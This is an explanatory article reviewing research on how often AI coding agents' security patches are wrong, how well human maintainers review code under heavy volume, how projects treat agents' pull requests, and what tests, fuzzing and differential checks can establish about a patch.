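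Besides comparing values, SpEL can call Java code, including code that starts other programs on the server. Security Point Break's *Spring AI Patches Critical RCE Flaw in SimpleVectorStore* (2026) explains that this is dangerous when an application lets an outsider choose the label, here `country`. An attacker can supply a label containing a quotation mark and a bracket, which end the label early. The evaluator then runs whatever follows as part of the expression.

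Both models often escaped selected characters, marking them so that the evaluator reads them as plain text. This stops the attack in the bug report, but the evaluator can still run any Java code that reaches it. An attacker may find a character the patch doesn't cover or another route to the evaluator.

The root-cause fix replaces the evaluator with a restricted one that can't call arbitrary code, so an attacker who gets an expression past the first line of defence has nothing dangerous to call. Both patches stop the original attack, so a reviewer has to know what Spring Expression Language (SpEL) can do to tell them apart.

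1Password found this kind of fragility in more than a third of the patches it placed in the first two rows of the table, so even the 26 percent includes many patches that a careful maintainer would send back. According to the summary on 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* page, 17 percent of all patches were robust fixes. Hoodlet, quoted by Underhill, said that 17 percent of only the clean patches were. The summary is probably right, since removing a little over a third of the 26 percent leaves about 17 percent.

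### More typical flaws, newer models and better set-ups

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a test of ten combinations of coding tool and model from February 2026 on the 63 planted vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge. The vulnerabilities cover many projects and types of bug and were not selected for difficulty. Each agent had a crashing input and up to three attempts. After each attempt, an automatic system ran the usual build, tests and crash replay. The team then reviewed all 630 patches by hand.

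The best combinations fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws (71 percent), and the weakest fixed about 36 (57 percent). Claude Code with an older model fixed 33 (52 percent) in the 2025 run by Zhang and colleagues.

In the same test, about 20 percent of the patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong for the best combinations, and about 40 percent for the weakest. A reviewer would care more about this error rate, because these patches look plausible when they reach a maintainer.

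The team sorted 145 of these wrong patches by fault, and some had more than one. The most common fault, found in 55 patches, was changing the program's normal behaviour. For example, an agent added a correct check for a missing value but made the function stop there, so it skipped the rest of its work. In 38 patches, the agent treated the symptom, for instance by enlarging a buffer when the mistake was a wrong length calculation. In 28, the agent found the right place but wrote a check that was too weak.

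A further 15 used a function or data type whose result the code couldn't safely trust, and another 15 used the wrong defence. In a variant of the Log4j flaw, many agents limited remote lookups to a short list of protocols, when the right fix was to turn the lookups off. The human reviewers couldn't agree on whether four of the patches were wrong. Some disagreement will remain however good the checking is, because a patch can be reasonable without being what the maintainers would have chosen.

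Results for a single model vary widely between tests. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (giovannigatti, 2026) evaluated GPT-5.5, one of the two models in the FLAWED study, on tasks built from 20 recent Python vulnerabilities. The model fixed only half of the tasks, and 60 percent when it had the full security advisory. The fixes were compact, but the model had a limit of 20 steps and no general command line, and in at least 16 of its 60 runs it never edited anything.

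*SoK: Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol fixed between 81 and 84 percent of the real vulnerabilities in another benchmark. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model anyone can download and run, fixed 80 percent. A success rate means little unless readers know which vulnerabilities were tested and which tools the model had.

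One failure in giovannigatti's test would have been hard to catch in review. JupyterHub, a server for shared programming notebooks, exempted two kinds of request from a check against forged requests, and one of the exemptions was the vulnerability. GPT-5.4 mini found the right file and identified the exemptions as too broad, but it removed the wrong one. The patched code passed all the existing tests but was still vulnerable.

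A better set-up can help the same model fix many more vulnerabilities. *AgenticRepair* (2026) compared two agents that used GPT-5.2 on 300 vulnerabilities. The plain agent fixed 44.7 percent, and the one with more information about the surrounding program fixed 73.3 percent.

In *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026), one agent writes a working attack and a second agent patches the program to stop it. The first agent then looks for a different way to exploit the same vulnerability in the patched program. The next patch must also block each new attack that works. Across 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, the attacking agent found another way to exploit the vulnerability in 41 percent of runs, after the patch had stopped the original attack.

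The researchers tested the final patches with separate attacks that neither agent had seen. The two-agent system stopped 84.7 percent of the attacks that the official fix blocks, compared with 78.1 percent for a single pass by Claude Code. These are shares of attacks, so they can't be directly compared with the shares of correct patches in other studies. They suggest that a determined second check finds many flaws but fixes only some of them.

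The *SoK* overview rates patching even higher for models that companies have released only to selected partners. Part of its evidence is that accepted fixes from a pipeline called the Defense Factory were rarely rolled back. But a fix is rolled back only when somebody notices a fault, so a fragile fix that nobody has yet attacked would count as a success.

None of these tests repeated the FLAWED experiment with a stronger set-up, so it is still unknown how much of that experiment's low rate came from the difficulty of the flaws and how much came from the constraints.

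### Which types of flaw are hardest

In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) had a model write five patches for each of 64 vulnerabilities in Java projects. Of the 319 patches usable for the analysis, only 24.8 percent compiled, stopped the attack and passed the project's tests. The table shows the paper's results by type of flaw, for types with at least 20 patches.

| Type of flaw | Patches | Fixed |
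|---|---|---|
| Infinite loop | 40 | 45% |
| Unsafe loading of external data in XML files | 25 | 40% |
| Path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder) | 25 | 20% |
| Cross-site scripting (running an attacker's code in a web page) | 30 | 17% |
| Permissions | 20 | 15% |
| Input validation | 40 | 0% |

The absolute rates are of little use today. The paper inconsistently identifies the model as both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Flash, and the model received only one prompt and could not use tools or run tests. Each row also covers only four to eight vulnerabilities, with five patches for each.

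The order of the rows is more informative because it has a plausible explanation. To fix an infinite loop, the model needs to find the condition that should end it, which the code usually shows. Fixing input validation requires knowing which inputs the application should accept, and the code may not specify them.

Results on easy repairs fit this explanation. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) describes a test of models repairing short pieces of insecure code, in which the strongest model repaired 90 percent. Success rates were often at or near 100 percent where a standard library offers one obvious replacement, such as a parameterised query, which keeps a user's text separate from the database command. The scoring checked only that the secure pattern had replaced the insecure one, so some of those repairs could have broken something else.

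Al-Maamari also found that the model did worse when the human patch was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.33. The length and complexity of the vulnerable code made no significant difference. The finding on patch size matches 1Password's experience with fixes that spread over several files.

Tests would have stopped most of the bad patches in this study. But of the 112 patches that compiled and passed every functional test, 33 (29 percent) still left the program open to attack. That rate is within Team Atlanta's range of 20 to 40 percent, although Team Atlanta's patches had also passed a replay of the original attack. Seven of the 20 patches for permission flaws passed the tests without fixing the flaw.

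Al-Maamari concludes that refining a failed patch is unlikely to help, because almost none scored close to full marks. But a patch gets no security credit unless it stops the attack, so a nearly correct patch gets the same security score as a completely wrong one. Iranmanesh and colleagues got better patches by refining them repeatedly.

### Flaws that a patch adds

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for vulnerabilities introduced by patches for more than 20,000 issues from Python projects on GitHub. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary bugs and feature requests, where security would not have been a focus for the developer or the model.

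The researchers ran three automatic code scanners on each program before and after the patch. They counted a new warning only if at least two scanners had flagged the same file and a person then judged the problem to be real. By this strict count, Meta's Llama 3.3 added 135 vulnerabilities, while human developers resolving the same issues added 12. One issue was a request for stronger password hashing, which protects stored passwords if someone steals the database. The model added a check that used MD5, an old method that is quick to crack.

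Llama 3.3 is an old model, and the gap looks much smaller for a recent one. On a subset of 2,294 issues, GPT-5.4 nano added three vulnerabilities and the developers added two. With counts that low, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Giving agents more freedom to act may add risks. OpenHands, an agent that can run commands and create files, added 44 vulnerabilities on the same subset, 35 of them in three issues. For one of those issues, it produced a change of more than 500,000 lines. Three other agents added between two and four vulnerabilities each. New vulnerabilities were more common when changes touched many files and when reports left out the expected behaviour or the steps to reproduce the bug.

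For most of these systems, the rate is well under one percent of issues. In the FLAWED study, it was about 4.5 percent, and counting the 224 errors that the graders missed would raise it to roughly 8 percent. One would expect a higher rate there, because a security fix changes code that attackers can already reach. The strict counting by Sajadi and colleagues also misses any flaw that only one scanner can detect.

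Sometimes a patch is wrong because the vulnerability report is wrong. curl's developers give an example from Anthropic's OSS Scanner in which the program did not have the reported flaw, but the proposed fix would have introduced it.

### How often people get it wrong

Human developers also write faulty fixes. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Yin, Yuan and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Between 14.8 and 24.4 percent of the fixes were wrong and had affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous tasks, 39 percent were wrong. Developers who had never worked on the affected files before wrote 27 percent of the faulty fixes.

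That study covered bugs of all kinds. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. About 7 percent of the fixes left the vulnerability partly open, and nearly 5 percent caused other problems in the software.

Both figures are probably too low, because they include only faults that somebody later noticed, and some go unnoticed for years. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe one in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. In 2016, the maintainers added a check that each file's path begins with the target folder's path. If that folder is `/tmp/x/target`, a file bound for `/tmp/x/target_EVIL` passes the check, because its path begins with the same characters. The maintainers corrected this more than nine years later by comparing against the folder's path plus a slash.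 In official fixes, the researchers found 14 such gaps that the projects themselves later closed.

Other first attempts have failed in similar ways. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) describes how the original patch for CVE-2018-7191 added a check on a device's name and introduced a new vulnerability. Android's Stagefright flaw, which let an attacker take over a phone with a multimedia message, went through more than twenty incomplete fixes, according to *Fuzz to the Future*. Two of the open-source projects in 1Password's study also got their first patches wrong, according to flyingpenguin. One mistake was the kernel's off-by-one error. The other was in freenginx, a web server whose maintainers replaced a patch from Trail of Bits with one of their own that let any client crash the server.

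Attackers use such gaps. Maddie Stone of Google Project Zero studied zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. In *Déjà vu-lnerability* (2021), she found that six of the 24 detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. For the first half of 2022, she found that at least nine of 18 were variants of previously patched vulnerabilities, and argued that better patches and tests could have prevented them.

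Li and Paxson's 7 percent error rate for human patches and Team Atlanta's 20 percent for machine-generated ones aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that models are three times as error-prone as people. The human patches had already been through whatever review the project does, and Li and Paxson counted them as wrong only if a fault came to light afterwards. The machine-generated patches came straight from the agent, and experts searched each one for faults. Human first drafts would surely do worse than 7 percent under the same scrutiny, but nobody in these studies measured how much worse.

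### What a reviewer should expect

The easiest fixes replace an insecure call with a standard safe one in a single place. When a strong model writes these fixes, reviewers should expect up to about one in ten to be wrong, and fewer where there is only one sensible replacement.

When a patch for an ordinary flaw with a crashing input stops the crash and passes the project's tests, a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that it is wrong is one in five for a good agent from early 2026 and two in five for a weak one. Newer models are probably better, but assuming a rate much below one in ten would be optimistic without a test on the project's own code. At one in five, if errors are independent, a maintainer who merges five such patches unread has a 67 percent chance of merging at least one wrong patch.

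Hard fixes involve several files, a permission rule, or a decision about which inputs are valid. When a model makes a single attempt at one on default settings, the patch is more likely wrong than right, and only about a quarter of such patches will be clean. A patch is more likely to be right if a second agent has attacked it and the sender includes the failed attacks, but no study gives a reliable figure for flaws this difficult. A small, tidy patch is especially suspect here because it may close only one of several routes to the flaw.

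## How well do people review code under heavy volume?

When a good agent's patch has passed the automatic checks, a maintainer should still assume about a one-in-five chance that it is wrong. The reviewer's chance of catching a bad patch depends on how fast they read, how many other requests are waiting, whether they are looking for security flaws, and probably how rare bad patches are.

Researchers have studied these factors mostly with ordinary bugs, and mostly before AI agents wrote patches. None of the studies below examined a volunteer reviewing fifty machine-generated security fixes in a week, but they give a rough idea of what a competent reviewer catches under better conditions.

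### How fast can a reviewer read?

The best evidence on review speed comes from developers checking their own work. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. The developers followed the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers record the time they spend on each step and the defects they find. The researchers used these records to calculate the share of defects each review removed.

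Reviews at the recommended pace of 200 lines of code per hour or slower caught more than half of the defects but missed a large minority. Speed still mattered after the researchers accounted for the developers' ability. These developers already knew what the code was for, whereas a maintainer reading a stranger's patch has to work that out. But the developers may also have repeated their own misunderstandings.

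The code review speed limits that developers quote most often come from a study at Cisco, summarised in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Over ten months ending in May 2006, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews of changes to a conferencing product. Smart Bear Software made the review tool they used and also did the analysis, so it had an interest in showing that reviews with its tool work.

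In Smart Bear's study, reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a change exceeded 200 lines. The company recommended reviewing at most 200 to 400 lines in one sitting, going no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and taking a break after 60 to 90 minutes. A commentary by Conley quotes the study's finding that reviewers going faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects than average in 87 percent of cases.

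The evidence for these limits is weaker than it looks. Unlike Kemerer and Paulk, Smart Bear didn't know how many defects the code contained, only how many the reviewers found. If a reviewer goes through a large change quickly and finds few defects, they may have been careless or the code may have been simple and repetitive, and the figures would look the same either way. The 2,500 reviews also covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 each, so either Cisco's developers often exceeded the recommended limit or a few very large changes pulled up the average.

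In about 15 percent of the Cisco reviews, the author had added notes for the reviewers beforehand, and the reviewers found hardly any defects. The authors may have caught their own mistakes while explaining the code, or the notes may have led the reviewers to check only what the notes described. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had caught their own mistakes, because reviewers often argued with the notes. Reviewers checking only what the notes describe is a bigger worry with AI agents, because an agent can write a fluent explanation of a wrong patch as easily as of a right one.

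Lines per hour is also a poor guide for small security fixes. At 200 lines an hour, the one-line fix that limits the number of colours in the image library would take 18 seconds to review. Finding its fault takes far longer, because the fault is visible only from the surrounding code. The speed limits are more useful for estimating how little of a big patch a maintainer has time to review. A careful reader could get through perhaps 1,000 changed lines in a working day of five one-hour sessions.

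### Does a longer queue mean more missed bugs?

At Mozilla, reviewers with more requests waiting missed bugs slightly more often. Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, examined 28,127 reviews of changes that Mozilla accepted in 2013. They traced the lines that each later bug fix removed or rewrote back to the change that had last touched them. If that earlier change had passed review, they counted the review as having missed a bug.

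By this method, 54 percent of the reviews missed at least one bug, which is probably an overestimate. Mozilla's tracker files feature requests and bugs together, so a review can be counted as missing a bug when someone later rewrote the code to add a feature. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that 9 percent of the suspect changes had been flagged only because of formatting, comments or blank lines. The figure also leaves out the bugs that reviewers caught, so it isn't the share of bugs they missed.

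The researchers then fitted a linear model of the chance that a review misses a bug. Across all of Mozilla, two of its terms were

0.017 × log(q + 1) and 0.102 × log(s + 1),

where q is the number of requests waiting for the reviewer and s is the number of lines changed. If these are natural logarithms, a queue that grows from 4 requests to 19 adds about 2.4 percentage points. In Firefox for Android, where the effect was largest, it adds about 6 points. A patch that grows by the same factor, from 49 lines to 199, adds about 14 points.

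So the size of the patch mattered several times as much as the length of the queue. More experienced reviewers did slightly better. All the factors together explained only 12 to 17 percent of the variation between reviews, and the model is of little use for predicting how well someone reviews when their queue suddenly holds hundreds of requests.

The queue effect also may not be causal. The people with the longest queues may be the experts on the most difficult code, which has more bugs whoever reviews it. Another result shows how such correlations can mislead. In two of the four data sets, reviews with more comments from the reviewer missed more bugs, probably because reviewers comment more on patches that already have problems.

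The result for "super reviews" is easier to trust. Mozilla requires this extra review by a senior developer for changes to its core infrastructure. Reviews of those changes were about 14 percentage points less likely to miss a bug, even though such changes are probably riskier than most. This is the strongest sign in the Mozilla data that a second, expert reviewer helps, but a project short of reviewers would find this extra review especially hard to provide.

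In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications, and the graphics and image-analysis toolkits VTK and ITK. For each component, they compared the number of bugs found after release with the share of its changes that someone had reviewed. Components with a smaller share of reviewed changes tended to have more bugs, but the link was significant in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0, 87 percent of the components that had bugs after release had had every change reviewed.

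How changes were reviewed seemed to matter more. In all three releases with enough data, fully reviewed components had more bugs when more of their changes had no discussion. In Qt 5.0, the model predicted five extra bugs for a component where at least 84 percent of changes were approved only by their own authors. Approving changes faster than 200 lines an hour was significantly linked to bugs only in Qt 5.1.

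These results didn't hold up well when Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis on the original Qt data and then on Google Chrome in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* A given measure of review appeared to matter in some releases but not others, and this also depended on which other variables they kept in the model. Models without any review measures fitted as well or better. Past bugs, the size of the component and who had written it were much more reliable predictors.

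Krutauz and colleagues then mapped how the variables depended on one another and found no direct link between the review measures and later bugs. Files with a long history of bugs tended to get changes that nobody discussed, and those files went on to have more bugs. The lack of discussion may therefore be a symptom of neglected code.

Chrome requires review for every change, so its data can only compare more thorough reviews with less thorough ones and can't show that review is useless. Nobody can use these correlations to calculate how many more bad patches a project would accept if its review load doubled.

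Experiments avoid the problem by assigning conditions at random, but they are small. In one, researchers drew teams of one, two or four people from a pool of 11 experienced developers to inspect code, and team size made no significant difference to the share of defects found. This conflicts with the result for super reviews, unless the benefit at Mozilla came from the second reader's seniority rather than from simply having a second reader.

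### Do reviewers notice security flaws?

Security flaws are harder to notice than many other bugs because the program works normally until somebody attacks it. Many reviewers also aren't looking for them. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, most of whom worked on software where security matters. When asked what they focus on during review, only nine mentioned security. When later asked about security directly, 111 said they always consider it.

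Developers who know they are looking for vulnerabilities still miss many. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013), 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experienced developers weren't reliably better. Developers who reported more real flaws also reported more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may just have been a greater readiness to report flaws.

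Later experiments tested how much prompting reviewers helps. In one, 146 developers reviewed a change that failed to check outside data properly, the same broad kind of mistake as in the image library. Those who saw a version in which the attack was easy to picture found the flaw more often. The researchers then told those who had missed it that the code contained a vulnerability. Many then found it, but 60 people, about four in ten of all participants, still could not.

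In a second experiment, with 150 participants, asking reviewers to focus on security raised their chance of finding the vulnerability about eightfold compared with an ordinary review request. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when the checklist was tailored to the change. A one-sentence reminder takes almost no effort, so a project might as well include one in every review request.

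The description of a security patch is also a kind of reminder, but it directs attention to the flaw that the patch is meant to fix. It usually presents the change as correct, whereas the reminder in these experiments warned people that the change itself might be wrong. The JupyterHub patch described earlier removed the wrong exemption from a security check. A reviewer would have been thinking about exemptions and could easily have approved the patch after seeing one removed.

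### What if most of the patches are good?

People miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with a simulated airport baggage screening task, in which volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. They also decided more quickly that an image contained no tool when tools were rare.

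If the same happens in code review, a maintainer who has approved dozens of good patches in a row will be more likely to miss the next bad one. This is an inference from a visual search experiment, in which volunteers looked at each image for a few seconds and would recognise a tool on sight. A reviewer may think about a patch for half an hour and doesn't know in advance what a bad one looks like. On the other hand, the volunteers soon learned of their mistakes, while a maintainer may find out years later or never.

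None of the code-review experiments above tested this, because none varied how common the flaws were. They all gave people code with a vulnerability in it, and some participants probably guessed that. Their detection rates are therefore likely to be higher than those in a real queue, where most patches are fine.

Better agents should still reduce the number of bad patches that projects accept, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Similarly, a 7 percent miss rate lets 35 tools through when 1,000 images contain 500 tools, while a 30 percent miss rate lets three through when they contain ten.

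Wrong patches are currently far more common than one in a hundred. The rare-target effect is more relevant to patches that add a new vulnerability, which are much less common. Deliberately harmful changes are probably rarer still, and a reviewer who has never seen one is poorly prepared to notice the first.

### How do maintainers treat security patches from agents?

Two groups have studied real security changes by AI agents, using the same public collection of 33,596 GitHub pull requests. Five agents wrote the pull requests: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Nearly all date from the first three quarters of 2025, so they come from much weaker models than today's.

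Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched the collection for security terms, checked the matches by hand and kept 1,293 pull requests. About 500 of these fixed a vulnerability. The others added features such as login checks, updated libraries or changed settings. For comparison, they collected human-written pull requests from the same projects, including 634 about security.

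| Pull requests | Merged | Median hours until closed |
|---|---|---|
| Security, by agents | 61.5% | 3.92 |
| Other, by agents | 77.3% | 0.11 |
| Security, by people | 79.2% | 7.00 |
| Other, by people | 83.5% | 4.41 |

Vulnerability fixes had the lowest merge rate of the agents' security changes, at 53.9 percent. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that maintainers examine agents' security changes more strictly than agents' other changes, and the security changes drew more than twice as many comments. But most of the difference in merge rates between the two groups disappears among pull requests of similar size.

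The researchers measured size by the number of words in the description, the only measure they had for every pull request. When the description was short or medium in length, maintainers merged about 86 percent of security changes and 84 percent of the others. Security changes did worse only in the group with the longest descriptions, where maintainers merged 53 percent of them and 60 percent of the others. Three-quarters of the agents' security changes were in this group, compared with 29 percent of their other changes. Agents' security changes seem to be merged less often mainly because they are larger.

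The difference in time is also misleading. Codex wrote about two-thirds of the collection, and half of its non-security changes closed within about a minute, presumably because the developer who had asked for the change merged it straight away. This pulls the overall median for non-security changes down to seven minutes, which makes security changes appear to take 36 times as long. When each agent is considered separately, its security changes took between 1.2 and 3.5 times as long as its other changes.

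Even some security changes went through too quickly to leave time for review. Half of Codex's security pull requests closed within about four minutes, and maintainers merged 87 percent of them. Most had short descriptions. A developer who runs Codex may read the change before opening the pull request, but the records can't show whether anybody did. Copilot's security pull requests took a median of 18 hours to close, and only half were merged.

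Reviewers are most likely to run short of time on large changes. The security changes that maintainers merged averaged 1,873 changed lines, by one of the paper's counts, which would take more than nine hours to read at 200 lines an hour. A few huge changes probably inflate the average, and some of the lines may be tests or generated files that need less attention. Still, probably few maintainers spent a full day on each change.

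In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues used stricter search terms and had a language model confirm the matches, which left 675 pull requests. Maintainers had merged 354, closed 219 without merging and left 102 open. Excluding the open ones, the merge rate is 62 percent, almost exactly what Siddiq and colleagues found. The two studies presumably share many pull requests, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

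Rabbi and colleagues also ran Semgrep, a tool that searches code for insecure patterns, on each project before and after the agent's change. In 104 cases (15.4 percent), the change added at least one warning. From their breakdown by agent, we can calculate that Semgrep flagged 14 percent of merged pull requests (51 of 354) and 13 percent of rejected ones (29 of 219). The changes that maintainers accepted were therefore about as likely to add a warning as the ones they rejected.

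The 14 percent of merged changes that Semgrep flagged were not necessarily dangerous, because Semgrep raises many false alarms and the researchers didn't check its warnings by hand. Sajadi and colleagues, who counted more strictly, found far lower rates. Maintainers were right to ignore the warnings if nearly all were false, but if a fair number were real, review did nothing to filter out flaws that a free tool could find in minutes. The data don't show which was the case, but they contain no sign that maintainers were catching such flaws.

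The reasons for rejection don't suggest much close reading either. Two of the researchers classified all 219 rejected pull requests:

| Reason | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 38.8% |
| Closed after a period of inactivity | 12.3% |
| Introduced bugs or broke existing interfaces | 10.5% |
| Poor design | 5.9% |
| Added nothing of value | 5.5% |
| Somebody else had already made the change | 5.0% |
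| Unclear comments | 5.0% |
| Failed or missing tests | 4.1% |
| Code style | 3.7% |
| Other reasons | 9.2% |

In half of the cases, nobody gave a reason or the request expired. Only about a quarter of the rejections were for an identified technical fault. Some of the unexplained rejections may have followed a careful reading, but a rejection on its own doesn't show that the reviewer found anything wrong. It also doesn't teach the sender what to do better, so the next patch may well have the same fault.

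Projects with more open pull requests accepted fewer of the agents' security changes. In the researchers' model, doubling the number of open requests was associated with about 13 percent lower odds of a merge, but no difference in how long a decision took. This pattern could arise because overloaded maintainers turn patches away instead of reading them more slowly, or because strict projects both accept fewer patches and build up longer queues.

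Pull requests with tests had half the odds of being merged as those without, even after adjusting for the number of lines added. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that agents' tests were noisy or unconvincing. The result weakens the case that agents can win trust by including tests with their fixes.

### Do reviewers distrust AI-written code?

Maintainers gave distrust of AI as the reason for rejecting only four (1.8 percent) of the rejected pull requests that Rabbi and colleagues classified. The gap of about 18 percentage points between the merge rates for agents' and people's security changes might reflect unstated distrust, worse patches or larger ones. Siddiq and colleagues didn't compare agents' and people's changes of the same size.

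An earlier study compared pull requests from Claude Code and from people across 157 projects and found a much smaller gap. Maintainers accepted 84 percent of Claude Code's pull requests and 91 percent of people's. The shares merged without revision were also similar, at 55 and 58 percent. Maintainers who were systematically suspicious of AI-written code would probably ask for changes to it more often.

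None of these studies showed reviewers the same patch under a person's name and under an agent's, which would be necessary to isolate distrust. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel, 2026) describes a plan for a related study, but no results have been published yet. The researchers intend to check whether pull requests that discuss a vulnerability fix one, and how reviewers respond, separately for people and agents. Their results could show whether security language sways maintainers, but not whether the author's identity changes how carefully they read.

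Too much trust would be more dangerous than too little. A maintainer who rejects a good patch can still fix the flaw another way, but if they accept a bad one, everyone will think the flaw is fixed.

### What maintainers say they do

The Linux Foundation, which supports many large open-source projects, surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers. Zorz (2026) reported the results in October in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of the changes their projects receive are "low quality or AI-generated", rising to close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. Because the question combines low-quality changes with AI-generated ones, many of which are good, these estimates don't show how many bad patches arrive.

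Large projects have more reviewers, but their maintainers reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews. They now worry more about burnout than about the quality of AI-assisted code, while maintainers of smaller projects still worry most about quality. The survey may understate the strain because maintainers who have stopped reviewing are unlikely to have answered it.

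About a third of projects have a formal policy that allows AI-assisted contributions, and a tenth ban them. The rest have no finished policy, and their maintainers mostly rely on knowing the contributor or read the code themselves. About a quarter of maintainers have no check, though Zorz doesn't make clear whether this means a quarter of all maintainers or only of those without a policy.

Either way, the figure is imprecise. If all 234 respondents had been maintainers, the margin of error on a quarter would be between five and six percentage points, but many were contributors, so the actual margin is wider. "No check in place" may also mean that the project reviews AI-assisted changes like any others, rather than merging them unread. Even on that reading, some projects have only their usual review to check a plausible patch before it reaches the main code.

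Knowing the contributor is a weaker safeguard than it used to be. About one in five contributors who use AI never mention it, so a patch from a familiar name may be the unedited work of an agent. Only six in ten say they review AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, and the true share may be lower because people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys.

Undisclosed AI use also blurs the comparison between agents and people. Some of the 634 security changes that Siddiq and colleagues attribute to people were probably written with AI help, and maintainers reviewed them without knowing this. If those patches were merged as often as the rest of the group, part of the agents' lower merge rate would come from the changes being labeled as an agent's work or from having no person take responsibility for them.

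Three in four maintainers now use AI tools to help vet contributions, usually to summarise a change or look for logic errors, so some approvals already depend partly on another model's output. People who use AI estimate that it cuts their review time by more than 40 percent, but these estimates don't measure how many faults the faster reviews missed. About one developer in five says that AI slows down work on the most complex tasks.

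## What can tests and fuzzing prove about a patch?

An automatic check applies the same standard to every patch, while a maintainer may read the fiftieth of the week less carefully than the first. Checks also save people from having to read the bad patches that fail them. How much a pass should reassure a project depends on whether the check tests that the patch closes the flaw, that it leaves everything else working, or that it adds no new flaw.

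The table lists the main checks, roughly from weakest to strongest. Fuzzing needs a harness, a small program that passes generated inputs to the code under test.

| Check | Evidence for | Cost | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patched program compiles | None of the three | Usually minutes of computing | Everything the program does when it runs |
| The original proof of concept no longer works | Flaw closed, for one input | Seconds after the build | Other inputs, and other places with the same mistake |
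| Existing tests pass | Everything else works | Minutes to hours of computing | Behaviour that nobody wrote a test for |
| Sanitizers stay silent during the tests | No new memory errors | The same tests, at perhaps half the speed | Wrong results, and code the tests never run |
| Varied proofs of concept also fail | Flaw closed, for a family of inputs | Some minutes of computing, and a way to generate variants | Routes to the flaw that no variant takes |
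| Fuzzing around the change finds nothing | Flaw closed, no new crashes | Hours or days of computing, and a harness | Rare inputs, and faults that cause no crash |
| Old and new versions behave alike on harmless inputs | Everything else works | A way to record outputs, and a person to judge the differences | Mistakes that both versions share |
| A formal proof holds | Whatever the proof states, for every input | Often days or weeks of expert work | Everything the proof doesn't state |

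### Replaying the attack and running the tests

Most machine-generated patches have already passed the first three checks when they arrive, because the agent ran them itself. Replaying the proof of concept then adds less than it seems to. The agent edits the code until the attack stops working, so the attack is bound to fail on the finished patch. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe this as using the same evidence twice. An independent check needs an attack that the agent hasn't seen.

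A replay can also fail for reasons unrelated to the patch. If the build breaks, the harness is missing or the run times out, no crash appears, and a script that checks only for crashes would count that as a fix. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore record whether the attack works, the patch blocks it, or the run is inconclusive.

Sanitizers make the project's existing tests more sensitive but don't add inputs. As *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out, two patches can pass the same replays, tests and fuzzing even though only one repairs the cause.

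### Meta's baseline from 2025

Meta (2025) measured how many patches fail when the checks get stricter. Its benchmark, AutoPatchBench, contains 136 vulnerabilities that fuzzers had found in C and C++ programs. In a first trial on 113 of the simpler ones, several models wrote patches that compiled and stopped the original crash for about 60 percent of the vulnerabilities. After two further checks, only 5 to 11 percent still had a passing patch.

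One of those checks was ten minutes of fuzzing. The other ran the patched program and the developers' fixed version on the same inputs, and compared the values of their variables after the patched function finished. This is a form of differential testing, which looks for differences between two programs that should behave alike.

Meta reports the results of every stage for one model, Llama 4 Maverick. The model produced 73 patches that stopped the crash. Of these, 44 passed fuzzing, and 12 of those also passed differential testing. Security experts read all 44 patches that passed fuzzing and accepted five.

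Differential testing passed all five correct patches and rejected 32 of the 39 incorrect ones, so it would have saved the experts most of their reading. But seven of the 12 patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Five correct patches are too few to show how often the method would reject a correct one. This could happen fairly often, because two programs can produce the same results with different intermediate values.

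The patch generator in this trial was deliberately basic and could change only one function, chosen from those active when the program crashed. The models are now old, but the trial is useful as a baseline for later work.

### Tests that developers write after the fix

When developers fix a vulnerability, they often add a test based on the proof of concept. The proof of concept shows only whether the program crashes, while the test also checks that the program does what it should with the same input.

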